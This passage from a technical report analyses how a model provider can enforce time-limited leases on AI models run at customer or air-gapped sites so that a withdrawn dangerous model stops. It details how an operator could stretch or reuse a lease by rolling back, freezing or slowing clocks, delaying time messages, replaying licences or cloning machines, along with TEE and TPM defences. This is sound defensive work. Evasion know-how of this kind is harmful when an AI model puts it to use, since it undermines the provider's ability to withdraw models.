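Leases for industrial and offline software tend to last weeks. GE's *Modifying Lease Expiry Period* gives an allowed range of 7 to 54 days, with a default of 21. For users who are mostly offline, 10Duke's *Support offline usage* suggests a lease of perhaps 30 days that the software renews whenever it connects.

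None of these vendors chose its terms with the withdrawal of a dangerous product in mind, so a model provider shouldn't just adopt their numbers. It would do better to set *L* + *G* to the longest revocation delay it can accept and make *R* as short as the broker can handle. If *L* − *R* + *G* is then shorter than a site's outages, the provider can try to shorten the outages by adding a second broker, or a second network link at the site, without letting a withdrawn model run any longer. Chubby usually runs five copies of its server, Microsoft advises having at least two KMS hosts for more than 50 clients, and NVIDIA supports clusters of up to nine licence servers that take over from one another. There may be no such remedy for a site that the provider can reach only by courier.

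### Should the model stop when the grace period ends?

A system that fails closed stops when it cannot confirm its permission, and one that fails open keeps running. *Raytime* (Amsüss, 2025) calls these choices "Fail safe (but fail)" and "Tolerate expired tokens" for small devices that lose power too often to keep a clock going.

The argument for failing closed follows from the formulas. Failing open makes *G* unlimited, so an operator can keep running a withdrawn model for as long as the machine stays offline. The lease then restricts only operators who would have obeyed a stop message anyway.

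If a lease fails open, the provider still knows who has the machine and can see that renewals have stopped, so it can phone the operator and eventually sue. That is probably enough for an unpaid bill, but it is much too slow if the model is found to have a dangerous capability. It may not help at all if the person misusing the model is an intruder in the operator's network.

Microsoft has moved partly towards failing open. Microsoft's *Appendix B* describes an early version of KMS in which a computer that had not renewed for 210 days entered a reduced mode and its user could not log in. According to the security guideline *S 4.343 Reactivation of Windows systems from a volume licence contract*, later versions of Windows show warnings instead, though these can also disrupt normal work. But Microsoft risks at most some unpaid copies by leaving Windows running.

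Failing open is easier to justify when the provider is at fault. Suppose the broker goes down and all its customers use the settings in the worked example. The machines keep running for 30 hours, then begin to stop, and six hours later every customer has lost the model. When the broker comes back, all of them need a new attestation and a new key at once. Renewals can also fail while the broker is running. NVIDIA fixed a bug in which a licence server, once moved to a new appliance, could not renew the licences it had issued before the move. Those licences stayed active despite the failed renewals. If the software had failed closed, an ordinary upgrade would have shut down machines whose owners had done nothing wrong.

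For a provider that fails closed, 30 hours seems long enough to repair a broker or switch to a standby, but not to recover from bankruptcy or the loss of its signing key. An independent organisation with the power to renew leases could cover those cases, but it would be one more party that someone could bribe, hack or pressure.

The hardest cases are those where a sudden stop is dangerous, such as a model that helps a hospital decide which patients to see first. One answer is that the hospital needs a fallback whether or not the model has a lease, because any server can fail without warning. NVIDIA similarly says in its licensing documentation that its products are not designed for medical, military or life-support uses, and leaves the risk to customers who use them that way. But a hardware fault usually stops only one machine, so a spare can take over, whereas a lapsed lease stops the spare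 too because both depend on the same provider. The fallback therefore has to work without the lease. It could be staff who can do the job by hand, or an older model that the provider is willing never to withdraw.

With such a fallback, failing closed seems defensible even in a hospital, because a lapse gives warning, unlike most hardware faults. The time from the first missed renewal to the stop is always *L* − *R* + *G*, or 30 hours in the example. But someone has to see the warning, and NVIDIA's licence system sends no email alerts unless an administrator sets them up. A hospital's runtime should raise the alarm at the first missed renewal, because waiting until the grace period begins would leave staff 12 hours to prepare instead of 30.

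## Why can a lease not rely on the host's clock?

The 30 and 36 hours in the worked example hold only if the runtime's clock is accurate. That is hard to guarantee on a machine the operator owns, because an administrator can change the system date in seconds and an ordinary program accepts whatever date the host gives it.

### A date or a length of time

A provider can set a lease to end on a fixed date or after a fixed duration. A lease "valid until 1 March" requires the runtime to have the current date, while one "valid for 24 hours after this challenge" only requires it to measure the time elapsed since the challenge.

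IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* works through the same choice for the results of attestation. If a result carries an expiry date, the receiver compares that date with its own clock. The sender's and receiver's clocks then have to agree roughly, so the parties need a secure way to synchronise them. If the result carries a lifetime instead, the receiver notes when it sent out a nonce and checks that

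*time now* − *time the nonce went out* < *lifetime*

Both times on the left come from the receiver's own clock, so it doesn't matter if that clock shows the wrong year. But the parties need an extra round trip and have to store the nonce for a while.

Elapsed time is usually enough for a lease, because the runtime counts the term from when it requests the lease. The count doesn't have to survive a restart, since the model key doesn't. The runtime needs a date only if the lease must end on a fixed day, such as the last day of a contract, or if the machine stores its lease on disk and resumes it after a power cut.

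A runtime that can measure elapsed time can also work out the date by getting one signed date from a time server and adding the time that has passed since. A lease therefore depends on a clock that keeps counting at the right speed, whether it expires on a set date or after a set duration.

### Four ways to stretch a lease

Suppose the runtime stops when its clock has advanced by *L*. A fast clock ends the lease early, which hurts only the operator. The provider has to worry about a slow clock, which lets the model run past the end of the lease.

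| What happens to the clock | Real length of the lease | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The host sets it back by *J*, *n* times | *L* + *nJ* | Refuse any reading lower than the last one |
| It stands still for a time *f* | *L* + *f* | Detect interruptions, then check another clock before continuing |
| It runs slow by a fraction ρ | *L*/(1 − ρ) | Compare its speed with a clock the operator cannot slow |
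| A message with the current time arrives late by δ | up to *L* + δ | Tie each message to a nonce and reject slow replies |

The third formula holds because a clock that is slow by ρ advances only 1 − ρ hours in each real hour. At 10% slow, a 24-hour lease lasts 26 hours and 40 minutes. At 50% slow, it lasts two days, and as ρ approaches 1, its length grows without limit.

The errors also combine. With the first three together, the lease really lasts

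*f* + (*L* + *nJ*)/(1 − ρ)

If the host sets its clock back six hours twice, stops it for three hours and slows it by 10%, a 24-hour lease lasts 43 hours of real time.

The effect of a frozen clock depends on what else stops. If the model keeps answering while its clock stands still, the operator gains *f* hours of service. If the operator pauses the whole TEE, the model answers nothing during the pause and the total service is still *L*, but the operator can save the unused hours for later. For example, it could pause a machine with 20 hours left on its lease, wait until the provider has withdrawn the model, and use the remaining time months afterwards.

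*On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes a toolkit for small devices that gives programs both kinds of clock. The local clock counts only while the protected program is executing, so a pause doesn't use up any of the lease. That would suit a limit on computing time, but not withdrawal. The global clock keeps counting during a pause, but any firmware that runs at the processor's highest privilege level can set the counter it relies on.

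### Where the error can enter

*SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025) reviews the security of digital clocks and divides timekeeping into three layers. In the bottom layer, a quartz crystal drives a hardware counter that starts from zero when the machine powers up. System software turns the count into a date, using the crystal's frequency and a starting time from the network. The network layer then corrects the clock's drift.

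Nasrullah and Anwar sort attacks by what happens to the clock. "Time travel" moves it backwards or forwards, "time warping" changes its speed, and increased uncertainty makes it less precise. Small losses of precision matter to a stock exchange but hardly at all to a lease measured in hours. They also class delayed time messages as uncertainty, though a message that arrives a day late does as much damage to a lease as setting the clock back a day.

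**Hardware.** A clock crystal's frequency changes with temperature, and researchers have altered one's frequency with a laser. The laser requires physical access, which most attackers lack but the operator has. Power-saving features can also change a processor's speed without the software clock accounting for it, but many current processors avoid this problem with counters that run at a fixed rate regardless of power saving.

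An operating system has to let some program adjust the clock to correct drift, and anyone with enough privilege can use the same interface. Nasrullah and Anwar treat this mainly as a problem of break-ins, and count 1,198 vulnerabilities found in the Linux kernel between 2018 and 2023, 549 of them critical. An operator already has administrator rights, so it can change the clock without exploiting any of them. On a machine that hosts several virtual machines, the hypervisor, the software that runs them, can also shift the counter that each one reads, using a feature that chip makers added for legitimate reasons.

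**Network.** A signature on a time message proves who sent it and what it says, but the message can still arrive late. The widely used Network Time Protocol (NTP) tries to allow for travel time. The client notes when it sends a request (*T*<sub>1</sub>) and when the reply arrives (*T*<sub>4</sub>), and the server notes when it receives the request (*T*<sub>2</sub>) and when it replies (*T*<sub>3</sub>). The client then estimates how far its clock is behind as

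θ = ((*T*<sub>2</sub> − *T*<sub>1</sub>) + (*T*<sub>3</sub> − *T*<sub>4</sub>))/2

This is right if both messages take equally long. If the two clocks agree and someone delays the reply by an hour, θ is minus 30 minutes, and a client that accepts this value sets its clock back by 30 minutes.

A client can limit the damage by rejecting replies that take too long, but it needs a reliable local clock to measure the delay. It can also query several servers by different routes. According to Nasrullah and Anwar, this fails against a device that all the routes pass through, and the operator's own router is such a device. They also cite a proof that delay attacks are fully preventable only if messages are certain to take the shortest path, which the internet cannot guarantee.

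The IETF document describes the same problem with epoch IDs, which are markers that a server broadcasts to show that a new period has begun. Anyone who can delay the markers can make old evidence look fresh. The receiver can detect missing or reordered markers if the transport supports it, but the IETF concedes that this doesn't prevent someone from delaying them.

The operator may block all time messages, leaving the runtime with only its own crystal. The crystal in a cheap device can drift by several minutes a day, and a more stable oven-controlled one by a few seconds a day. At five minutes a day, a 90-day lease could end seven and a half hours late. The allowance ε in Gray and Cheriton's formula can cover ordinary drift, but not a clock that someone is deliberately slowing, because the provider doesn't know ρ.

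### Why a TEE does not solve this by itself

A TEE protects memory and code, which does not in itself give it a trusted clock. Intel SGX, for example, protects part of a single program, called an enclave, but the operating system decides when the enclave runs and handles its access to timers and the network.

Intel once offered a clock for almost this purpose. Cen and Zhang's 2017 white paper, *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel Software Guard Extensions Platform Services*, describes a service for machines with no access to a time server and lists the expiry of media licences among its uses. The service supplied a count of seconds from some reference point, not a date, and an enclave could read the count twice to measure the time elapsed. The count came from a battery-backed clock in a separate security engine on the motherboard's chipset.

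Each reading came with an epoch value, which changed if someone replaced the battery or if the service became paired with a different engine. An enclave could detect from a new epoch that the interval between readings was unreliable. This deals fairly well with a clock that has been reset, but not with delay, since Nasrullah and Anwar report that a hostile operating system could hold back the answers.

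Intel SGX's trusted-time service is no longer an option for a large model. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) reports that its time call has been deprecated since 2020. Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces* says that enclaves on Linux servers cannot get trusted time through SGX, and that server hardware never had the component that supplied it. The suggested substitute is an outside time source, but the enclave reaches it through the untrusted part of the application, so the operator can delay the answer.

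Newer SGX processors let an enclave read the processor's own counter directly. The operating system can't change the counter while the enclave is running, but it can interrupt the enclave at any moment and alter the counter before letting the enclave continue. A later addition, AEX-Notify, lets an enclave detect that it was interrupted, but not for how long.

In *Triad*, Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer (2023) measured how long an enclave could run without interruption on a machine they had tuned for the purpose. The longest stretch was about 1.58 seconds. A 24-hour lease on that machine would span more than 50,000 stretches, each followed by an interruption of unknown length.

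Alder, Scopelliti and colleagues (2023) proposed four tiers of trusted clock, which Fernandez and colleagues summarise:

- T1 clocks never go backwards, and promise nothing else.
- T2 clocks are remote and trustworthy, but an attacker can delay their messages.
- T3 clocks are local, and an attacker can delay them only by interrupting the program.
- T4 clocks allow neither interruption nor delay.

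A T1 clock is useless for a lease, because a clock that advanced by only one second a day would still count as T1. A T3 clock should be good enough if the runtime detects each interruption and can find out how long it lasted. Newer TEEs that protect a whole virtual machine get closer to this by using processor counters that the host can't alter. Researchers have tried to do the same for enclaves by having several machines check one another.

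### Triad: three enclaves share the time

Triad runs a time service in three enclaves on a local network. Each updates a stored timestamp from its processor's counter many times per millisecond. After an interruption, an enclave marks its timestamp as tainted and stops giving out the time. It then requests the time from another enclave and uses the answer if that enclave has not been interrupted. If all three timestamps are tainted at once, the enclaves request the time from an external server.

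The system rarely needs the external server. In a 500-second run, it took about 307 million readings from local counters, about 1,730 from other enclaves and one from the external server. Each clock's average error was under a millisecond, and the largest was about 28 milliseconds.

Fernandez and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the operating systems but doesn't want the service to be unavailable for long. This assumption fits an operator who wants to keep using a withdrawn model well, because the operator gains nothing by stopping the clock service if the model refuses to answer without it.

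The original tests of Triad did not include attacks. When Bettinger and colleagues built their own version and attacked it, they found that one compromised machine could distort its own clock and pull honest machines' clocks forward. For a lease, a slow clock on the compromised machine is a bigger problem than these forward jumps, which make models stop early. In a later comparison, the compromised machine's clock lost about 93 milliseconds every second, which would extend a 24-hour lease to about 26 and a half hours.

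Triad's clocks also drifted without any attack, by 110 to 210 parts per million (ppm). The usual limit for NTP is 15 ppm, or 1.3 seconds a day. The difference might matter for a database, but even 210 ppm adds only 18 seconds to a 24-hour lease.

### TriHaRd: agreement without copying

*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2026), published in December 2025, redesigned the service. The enclaves no longer adopt each other's time and consult one another only to check whether they agree. The design has four sub-protocols.

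To synchronise with a time authority, each enclave first measures its counter's speed against a remote time server over a long interval, such as 100 seconds. It then polls the server about every 64 seconds and makes small corrections. The permitted disagreement is the drift limit multiplied by the polling interval, which is 15 ppm × 64 seconds, or 960 microseconds.

**B. Watching the local counter.** A dedicated thread compares the counter with the number of simple instructions the thread can execute in the same time. It also checks that the counter never goes backwards and doesn't leap ahead during an interruption. As in Triad, an interruption taints the clock, and the enclave must then check its time with an outside source. A hostile operating system could prevent these checks by never interrupting the enclave, so TriHaRd also taints the clock after 1.5 seconds without an interruption.

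**C. Checking with peers.** An enclave can clear the taint only if its clock agrees with those of *f* other enclaves and they also confirm the match. Sequence numbers prevent the host from passing off old answers as new.

**D. Giving out the time.** The enclave gives a program the time only if the enclave's clock has passed the checks with the authority and its peers and has not been tainted since. It also waits for the monitoring thread to make progress, in case the host has paused that thread.

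C requires *f* peers to approve an enclave's clock. This threshold works if an attacker controls the hosts of at most *f* enclaves out of *N* = 2*f* + 1, so *f* is 1 with three machines. An enclave on a compromised host has at most *f* − 1 compromised peers, so at least one honest peer has to approve its clock. An enclave on an honest host has at least *f* honest peers, so it can pass without approval from a compromised one.

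Without attacks, the clocks stayed within 50 microseconds of the reference on a single server and within 1 millisecond across several cloud machines. On the single server, the service was available at least 99.98% of the time. When the researchers attacked one of the three enclaves to slow its clock, its timestamps stayed within 130 microseconds of the correct time, but it was available only 60% of the time. Attempts to make a clock run fast made the enclave unavailable.

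These are good results for a lease, which could tolerate errors a million times larger. The lost availability also rightly falls on the owner who tampers with the machine, since their runtime answers more slowly while it waits for a valid timestamp. However, the evidence on how the system performs under attack is limited. All three enclaves and the time server ran on one machine with a simulated network delay, and the researchers put the altered counter values into the enclave's code instead of attacking it from outside.

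TriHaRd's requirement for an honest majority is harder to meet at a customer's site. If one company owns all three machines, it controls every host, but TriHaRd tolerates only one dishonest host. The provider or a third party could run some of the enclaves elsewhere, but TriHaRd is designed for machines in the same cluster with short delays between them. Distant peers would probably need a looser tolerance. That would be acceptable for a lease, but the experiments don't cover it.

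Even with honest peers, TriHaRd needs the remote time authority. An enclave begins with its clock marked as inconsistent and can't give out the time until it has agreed with the authority, so at an air-gapped site it could never give out the time. Moving the authority into the building would put it under the operator's control. A GPS receiver on the roof has the same weakness because, as Nasrullah and Anwar note, someone with physical access can feed it a false signal.

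A site that can reach a time authority every 64 seconds can presumably reach the key broker just as often. The provider could then issue ten-minute leases, and a clock running 10% slow would add only about a minute to each. TriHaRd can't run at the sites that need leases of weeks or months.

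## Which clocks keep trustworthy time without a network?

A machine without a network has to time its lease with hardware in the operator's building. The most accurate clock available is usually the one in the processor, but it loses its count in a power cut. The clocks that keep their count through a power cut have other weaknesses.

### Processor counters in TDX and SEV-SNP

Every x86 processor has a time-stamp counter, a register that counts up at a steady rate. In an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor can alter the counter's readings with a ratio and an offset, and can even stop the guest's time from moving forward (Dadhania, 2023, *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests*).

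SEV-SNP is AMD's technology for running a whole virtual machine as a TEE. Its SecureTSC feature calculates the guest's counter as

*scale* × *raw count* + *offset*

The raw count is the number of ticks since the processor was last reset, and writing a new value to the counter doesn't change that number. The scale and offset are in an encrypted page of the guest's memory. According to Patchew's *x86/sev*, a proposed change to Linux, the hypervisor can't alter them after launch. The raw count keeps rising while the virtual machine is paused, so an operator can't save up unused hours by pausing the machine.

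Intel's equivalent technology, TDX, gives each protected virtual machine a counter that starts at zero and only goes up. Intel software called the TDX module sits between the host and the virtual machine. Each time the host tries to run the virtual machine, the module checks whether the host has shifted the physical counter. If it has, the virtual machine does not run, according to Nakajima, an Intel engineer. The module keeps the virtual counter's offset in memory that only it can access. Linux treats this counter as reliable inside TDX, and Shutemov (2023), in *x86/tdx*, adds that the other available timers need the hypervisor's help and give less steady readings.

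The host still chooses the TDX counter's frequency when it creates the virtual machine. Gleixner, a Linux developer, gives the permitted range as 100 MHz to 10 GHz. If a runtime assumed 2.5 GHz and the host had chosen 100 MHz, the runtime's clock would run 25 times too slowly, and a 24-hour lease would last 25 days. The runtime therefore has to get the frequency from the TDX module, not from the host.

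On AMD machines, the guest reads the frequency from a protected register, but the value is typically off by about 0.2%. A 2025 patch on Patchew corrects this with a factor supplied by AMD's firmware. SecureTSC is optional and the host requests it at launch, so the runtime should refuse to start without it.

Neither technology gives the runtime a timer it can trust to go off on time. According to a message on the mailing list of Xen (2026), an open-source hypervisor, a malicious hypervisor can change the speed of a TDX guest's timer at any moment, so measuring that speed in advance is futile. A shutdown routine that waits for the timer might wait far too long, which is another reason to check the lease before each answer.

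Both counters measure only elapsed time. Intel's September 2025 TDX specification also covers a virtual real-time clock, but a provider should find out where that clock gets the date before relying on it. If the host supplies the date, the virtual clock is no more trustworthy than the host's own.

### The TPM's clock

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or a firmware equivalent, that holds keys and signs statements about the machine it is in. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) specifies four values that matter for a lease:

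- **Time** is the number of milliseconds since the timing circuit last gained power.
- **Clock** also counts milliseconds, but the chip saves it and continues from the saved value after a restart. Software can move it forwards but not back.
- **resetCount** goes up each time the TPM starts afresh.
- **restartCount** goes up after lesser interruptions, such as waking from sleep, and returns to zero at each full reset.

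The TPM includes Clock and both counts in every attestation it signs. It may add a fixed secret number to the counts, so that a verifier can't see their true values but can still tell when they change.

Clock does not have to advance while the chip has no power. Under the specification, software is expected to move it forward after each start, but at a customer's site the operator controls that software. A hostile operator can leave Clock where it was.

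The operator can also stop Clock from advancing while the machine is in use. The chip may save Clock as rarely as once every 2<sup>22</sup> milliseconds, or about 70 minutes. If the power fails between saves, Clock goes back to the last saved value, and a flag called Safe indicates that its readings may be repeats. The Trusted Computing Group describes an attack in which someone switches the machine on briefly, uses the time-limited resource, and cuts the power before the next save. On a chip with the longest interval, an operator who ran a model for an hour at a time could use this attack to keep a lease from ever expiring.

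The defence is to limit restarts as well as time, which is possible because resetCount rises with each restart. The specification's example is a permission that lasts for 20 minutes or two reboots. If a lease allowed 20 restarts, this trick could add at most about 23 hours of use. The limit would not measure how long the machine had been switched off between restarts.

The owner can also clear the TPM, which resets both Clock and resetCount to zero. Clearing the TPM destroys some of its keys, so the provider should tie the lease to one of them. An operator who clears the TPM to reset the clock then loses the lease.

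A hypervisor can emulate a TPM in software, and the operator could then control its clock. The runtime therefore has to check that the TPM's certificate chains back to a hardware maker it trusts. *SvTPM* (2019) protects an emulated TPM by running it in an SGX enclave, but it still needed an outside clock and used the chipset clock that Intel has since withdrawn for this purpose.

### T3E: reading the TPM from inside a TEE

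Hamidy, Philippaerts and Joosen (2023), in *T3E*, use a TPM to give SGX enclaves the time. The design works as follows:

1. During set-up, the enclave verifies the TPM, gets the current time from an outside authority, and stores the difference between that time and the TPM's.
2. The enclave keeps requesting new readings from the TPM, each with a nonce. It checks the signed reply and adds the stored difference.
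3. Between readings, the enclave can use the same time only a limited number of times. When it reaches the limit, it stalls until another reading arrives.

The limit is there because the readings pass through the operating system, which can delay them. Hamidy and colleagues calculate it as

*c*<sub>max</sub> = *average interval between TPM readings* / *average time for one operation*

Signed readings took an average of 30 to 402 milliseconds on three machines, one with a dedicated TPM chip and two with firmware TPMs, depending on the machine and the type of signature. If a reading takes 280 milliseconds and a language model takes 28 milliseconds to produce a token (a short piece of text), the limit is ten tokens. An operator who blocks all readings just before the lease ends therefore gets at most ten more before the model stalls.

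Hamidy and colleagues say that their design may not be ideal for services with little traffic, because ten uses can then last for hours. A clock that is hours late would be a serious problem for a service that timestamps documents, but it matters much less for a lease, because the operator still gets only ten tokens. Bettinger and colleagues make the more practical objection that the right limit depends on the code, the hardware and the number of requests. If the limit is too low, the model stalls even when nobody is attacking it.

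In a TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machine, the runtime can time each TPM reply with the protected counter and reject slow ones, so it doesn't need to limit uses. T3E also can't correct a TPM clock that runs slow, and the error can be large.

### Drift over a 90-day lease

The specification allows a TPM's clock to be 15% fast or slow before any adjustment. Software authorised by the TPM's owner or the machine's firmware can then adjust the clock's speed, in principle to correct the error. The Trusted Computing Group warns that in the worst case, an attacker with either authorisation may be able to make the clock run 32.5% fast or slow. The operator normally owns the TPM, so it has the owner's authorisation.

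With the formula *L*/(1 − ρ) for a clock that is slow by a fraction ρ, a 90-day lease really lasts:

| Clock | Error | Real length of the lease |
|---|---|---|
| Counter within the usual limit for network time | 15 parts per million | 90 days and 2 minutes |
| SecureTSC without the frequency correction, if slow | 0.2% | 90 days and 4.3 hours |
| TPM at the edge of its basic tolerance | 15% | 106 days |
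| TPM at the limit cited in the specification | 32.5% | 133 days |

Some servers' crystals may exceed the 15 parts per million tolerance, but even a crystal ten times worse would be off by only about 20 minutes after three months, which hardly matters.

The 32.5% figure may slightly overstate how slow a TPM can get. The specification derives it by compounding two 15% increases (1.15² = 1.3225), which describes a fast clock. Two successive 15% reductions leave a clock running at 72.25% of its proper speed, which would stretch the lease to 125 days. Some TPMs can't be slowed that much because their firmware doesn't support speed adjustments, according to an answer on the support site Launchpad. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* reached version 185 in March 2026, so a provider should check the limits in the version that its customers' chips follow.

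To be sure that the model stops within 90 real days even in the worst case, a provider would have to grant only 61 days of TPM time. An honest operator with an accurate TPM would then lose the model a month early, perhaps long before the next courier arrives.

It would be better to measure elapsed time with the processor's counter and use the TPM only to record restarts. The runtime can compare the two whenever the machine is on, and within minutes it would detect a TPM clock running a third too slowly.

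### Clocks with their own battery

A clock with a battery keeps counting when the machine is off, but that doesn't help if the operator can open the case and reset the clock. The clock, the battery and the key that signs its readings therefore all have to be inside a tamper-resistant boundary. Some hardware security modules, the devices banks use to protect their keys, contain such clocks. These modules usually let an administrator set the time, so for a lease the administrator has to be the provider.

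Software vendors already sell time-limited licences that work this way. Thales' *License Definition Input XML Templates* covers Sentinel keys, hardware devices that unlock software on the customer's machine. The Time and NetTime models contain a battery-backed real-time clock, while other models rely on a virtual clock called V-Clock.

When the battery in a Time key runs out, the key stops working for time-limited licences. The vendor can set the key in advance to switch to V-Clock, so that a flat battery doesn't stop a paying customer's software. The switch takes effect after the customer unplugs the key and plugs it back in. The vendor can turn this option off only while the battery still works.

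If an AI model has been withdrawn, the fallback gives the operator a reason to drain the key's battery, because the key would then use a virtual clock with no battery to keep it counting. A model provider should leave the fallback off and replace keys well before their batteries run out. Only the provider can supply replacements, so a remote site needs a spare.

V-Clock can also lock out an honest customer. If Sentinel detects tampering with the time, it can block licensed features until the vendor sends a file that resets the clock. Thales lets the vendor set the reset date or take it from a system clock. If the date comes from a system clock, the user should first check that the clock is right. A model provider should set the date itself, because it can't rely on the operator to make that check.

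An external clock also sends its readings over a cable the operator controls. The runtime needs to attach a nonce to each request and time the reply with its own protected counter. Otherwise, the operator could delay a reading by a month.

### What a machine can know after a power cut

Suppose a 90-day lease starts on 1 January. After 30 days the runtime saves the date, 31 January, and the operator switches the machine off. When it comes back on, the saved date proves only that it is 31 January or later, even if the operator can't replace that date with an earlier one. The actual date could be 1 February or 25 December.

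If the runtime continues from 31 January, the operator can save the remaining 60 days and use them after a withdrawal. The operator could do the same by pausing a TEE whose clock stops while paused.

Subtracting a fixed amount from the lease at each restart doesn't solve this. If the runtime subtracts a day, an honest operator loses a day for a two-minute reboot, while a hostile one that kept its machine off for a year still has 59 days left.

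Under the safest rule, a lease ends whenever the machine loses power, and the model then needs a new key release. This delays a connected site by a few minutes. At an isolated site, a power cut or routine maintenance the day after a courier's visit could leave users without the model for three months.

A site could avoid much of this by running a small clock service in a TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machine on a separate server with a backup battery. When the model's machine restarts, its runtime requests the elapsed time from the clock service, using a nonce and a limit on how long the reply can take. The runtime also has to verify the service by attestation, or the operator could substitute its own clock service. If the clock server loses power, it loses its count and the lease ends. An honest operator could run two or three such servers and restart them one at a time, so that each can get the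 time from another after it restarts. This shouldn't help a hostile operator, because a protected counter either keeps the correct time or stops.

### Time signals from outside

A machine that has lost track of time needs to get it from an outside source. Nasrullah and Anwar criticise trusted-time services for TEEs because they lack a secure way to synchronise with one.

Suppose a trusted source signs the message "It is now noon on 5 March". If the source never signs a date in advance, anyone who receives the message knows that noon on 5 March has passed, but not how long ago. The operator could have kept the message for a year, and the signature would still be valid.

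**Signed time on physical media.** A courier can carry a signed date into an air-gapped site on a disc. The 2001 internet standard for signed timestamps has an optional field for a nonce. If the courier also carries messages out, the runtime can send a new nonce with each request and check that the signed reply contains it, which limits how old the date can be.

For example, the runtime creates a nonce on 1 March and sends it out on a disc. The provider signs the nonce and the date on 5 March, and the reply arrives on 12 March. The runtime's counter shows that 11 days have passed since it created the nonce. The provider must have signed the reply during those 11 days, so today's date is between 5 and 16 March. To be safe, the runtime has to set its clock to 16 March. That is four days ahead of the true date, so a lease that ends on 31 March will stop on 27 March.

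This works only if the machine stays on throughout the exchange. If it loses power while the disc is away, the runtime can no longer measure how long ago it created the nonce.

Google introduced the **Roughtime** protocol in 2016 for clients that need approximately the right time from servers they don't fully trust. The IETF later adopted it as a draft standard, and Cloudflare has run a public server since 2018. The client sends a nonce, and the server returns it with a signed time and a margin of error. A client can query several servers in sequence and make each nonce depend on the previous reply. If one server gives the wrong time, the client has signed evidence of the inconsistency.

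Roughtime would suit a ship that has a satellite link for an hour a day. After a power cut, the runtime could get the date from several servers and keep time with the protected counter until the next contact. But the protocol needs messages in both directions, so an air-gapped site can't use it.

**Galileo.** Europe's Galileo satellites broadcast the time, so a site with a receiver can get the time without sending anything out. Their free authentication service, OSNMA, became operational in July 2025. The satellites broadcast short authentication codes with their navigation data and release the key for those codes about 30 seconds later. The keys form a chain, which lets a receiver check that each key is genuine and work out when the satellites were due to release it.

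A newly released key is therefore good evidence that a certain moment has passed, since nobody outside the system could have known the key earlier. It doesn't prove that the moment is recent, because the operator owns the antenna and its cable and can record the signal and play it back a month later. Once a key is public, anyone can also use it to forge navigation data for the period it covered. To reject such late signals, OSNMA receivers need a clock that is already accurate to within seconds or minutes, which a machine that has just lost power doesn't have.

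### Stopping when the signal stops

One-way signals can work like lease renewals. The provider sends out a signed signal at regular intervals, and the model shuts down if it receives no new one for *N* hours. To withdraw the model, the provider stops sending signals. Galileo can't replace the provider's signal because its satellites keep broadcasting after a withdrawal, so a lease that relies on satellite time alone still needs an end date.

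As with renewals, the runtime must not count from a signal's arrival, or the operator could save signals up and deliver them one at a time. It has to count from the time written in the signal. If *t* is the time in the latest signal and *e* is the runtime's own estimate of the present time, the model may run only while

*e* − *t* < *N*

Suppose the provider sends a daily signal and *N* is 48 hours. If the last signal goes out at noon on 10 March, the model stops at noon on 12 March, no matter how the operator spaces the deliveries.

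This version of the rule depends on *e*, which the runtime can't get from the signals alone. If the operator starts a machine with signals that are 60 days old and then delivers one a day, each signal looks fresh, and the machine stays 60 days behind. The runtime therefore needs an exchange with a nonce when it starts, and the reply that releases the first key can also provide the date. After that, a protected counter can keep *e* up to date.

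The local timer doesn't need to be very accurate, since a small error barely changes a 48-hour limit, but the operator must not be able to slow or stop it. If the runtime used a TPM clock running 32.5% slow, the 48-hour limit would last 71 hours. If the operator could freeze the timer, the model could run forever after the last signal.

The timer also has to keep running through a power cut, or the runtime has to repeat the nonce exchange after every restart. Otherwise, an operator could record the daily signals while the machine was off and deliver them later, one a day. If the machine had been off for 60 days, the operator could run the model for about 60 days after the provider's last signal.

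## How are old licences and saved states kept from being reused?

An accurate clock doesn't stop an operator from using the same licence twice. Suppose a provider sends an isolated site numbered licences, each good for 30 days from the moment the runtime accepts it. The runtime accepts licence 17 and writes the encrypted record "licence 17 used, last seen 3 March" to disk. The operator can't read or alter this record, but it controls the disk and can restore a copy from February, when licence 16 was the latest. The February copy decrypts without error because the TEE did write it. If the operator restores that copy when the 30 days end on 2 April, the runtime accepts licence 17 again and runs for another 30 days, even though its clock has been correct throughout.

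A fixed end date would close this gap, since a licence that ends on 2 April stops working on 3 April no matter how often the runtime has accepted it. But the operator could still copy the licence to ten machines before then. The runtime also has to remember things that an end date doesn't protect, such as the newest software version it has seen and the permissions the provider has cancelled.

### What an operator can reuse

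A renewal message is the easiest thing to reuse. If the broker's signed reply contains only "run for another 24 hours", the operator can record it once and replay it every day for years.

Angel, Basu and colleagues explain in *Nimble* that a TEE loses its memory when it stops, so a program has to keep any lasting data on storage outside the TEE. Encryption hides that data and reveals any change to it, but doesn't show whether it is the latest version. Their example is a service from the messaging app Signal that lets users recover a secret key with a short PIN. The service counts wrong guesses to stop anyone from trying every PIN. A dishonest host could make a few guesses, crash the program, restore the old count and guess again.

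A virtual-machine snapshot saves memory as well as disk, so restoring one would bring back even data that the runtime never wrote to disk, such as a nonce whose reply hasn't arrived. A TEE makes such a restore difficult because the processor destroys the keys that encrypt its memory at shutdown. Live migration is the exception, because it moves a running virtual machine to another server together with its protected memory. If the original kept running after the move, two machines would share one lease. A provider that doesn't need this feature can refuse to release the model key to any virtual machine that allows migration.

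An operator can also clone a machine by copying its image and disk to another server. The clone passes every check on its software, because the software is the same. Even if both clocks are right, the model runs on twice as many machines as the provider agreed to.

### Nonces and numbered licences

If the runtime accepts only signed replies that contain the nonce from its latest request, recorded replies can't be reused. The runtime doesn't need to store a record for this, because it can create another nonce after a restart. A connected site that gets a new key release after every restart therefore has almost nothing on disk worth rolling back. But the provider has to answer each request, so at an air-gapped site a courier has to carry the request out and the reply back.

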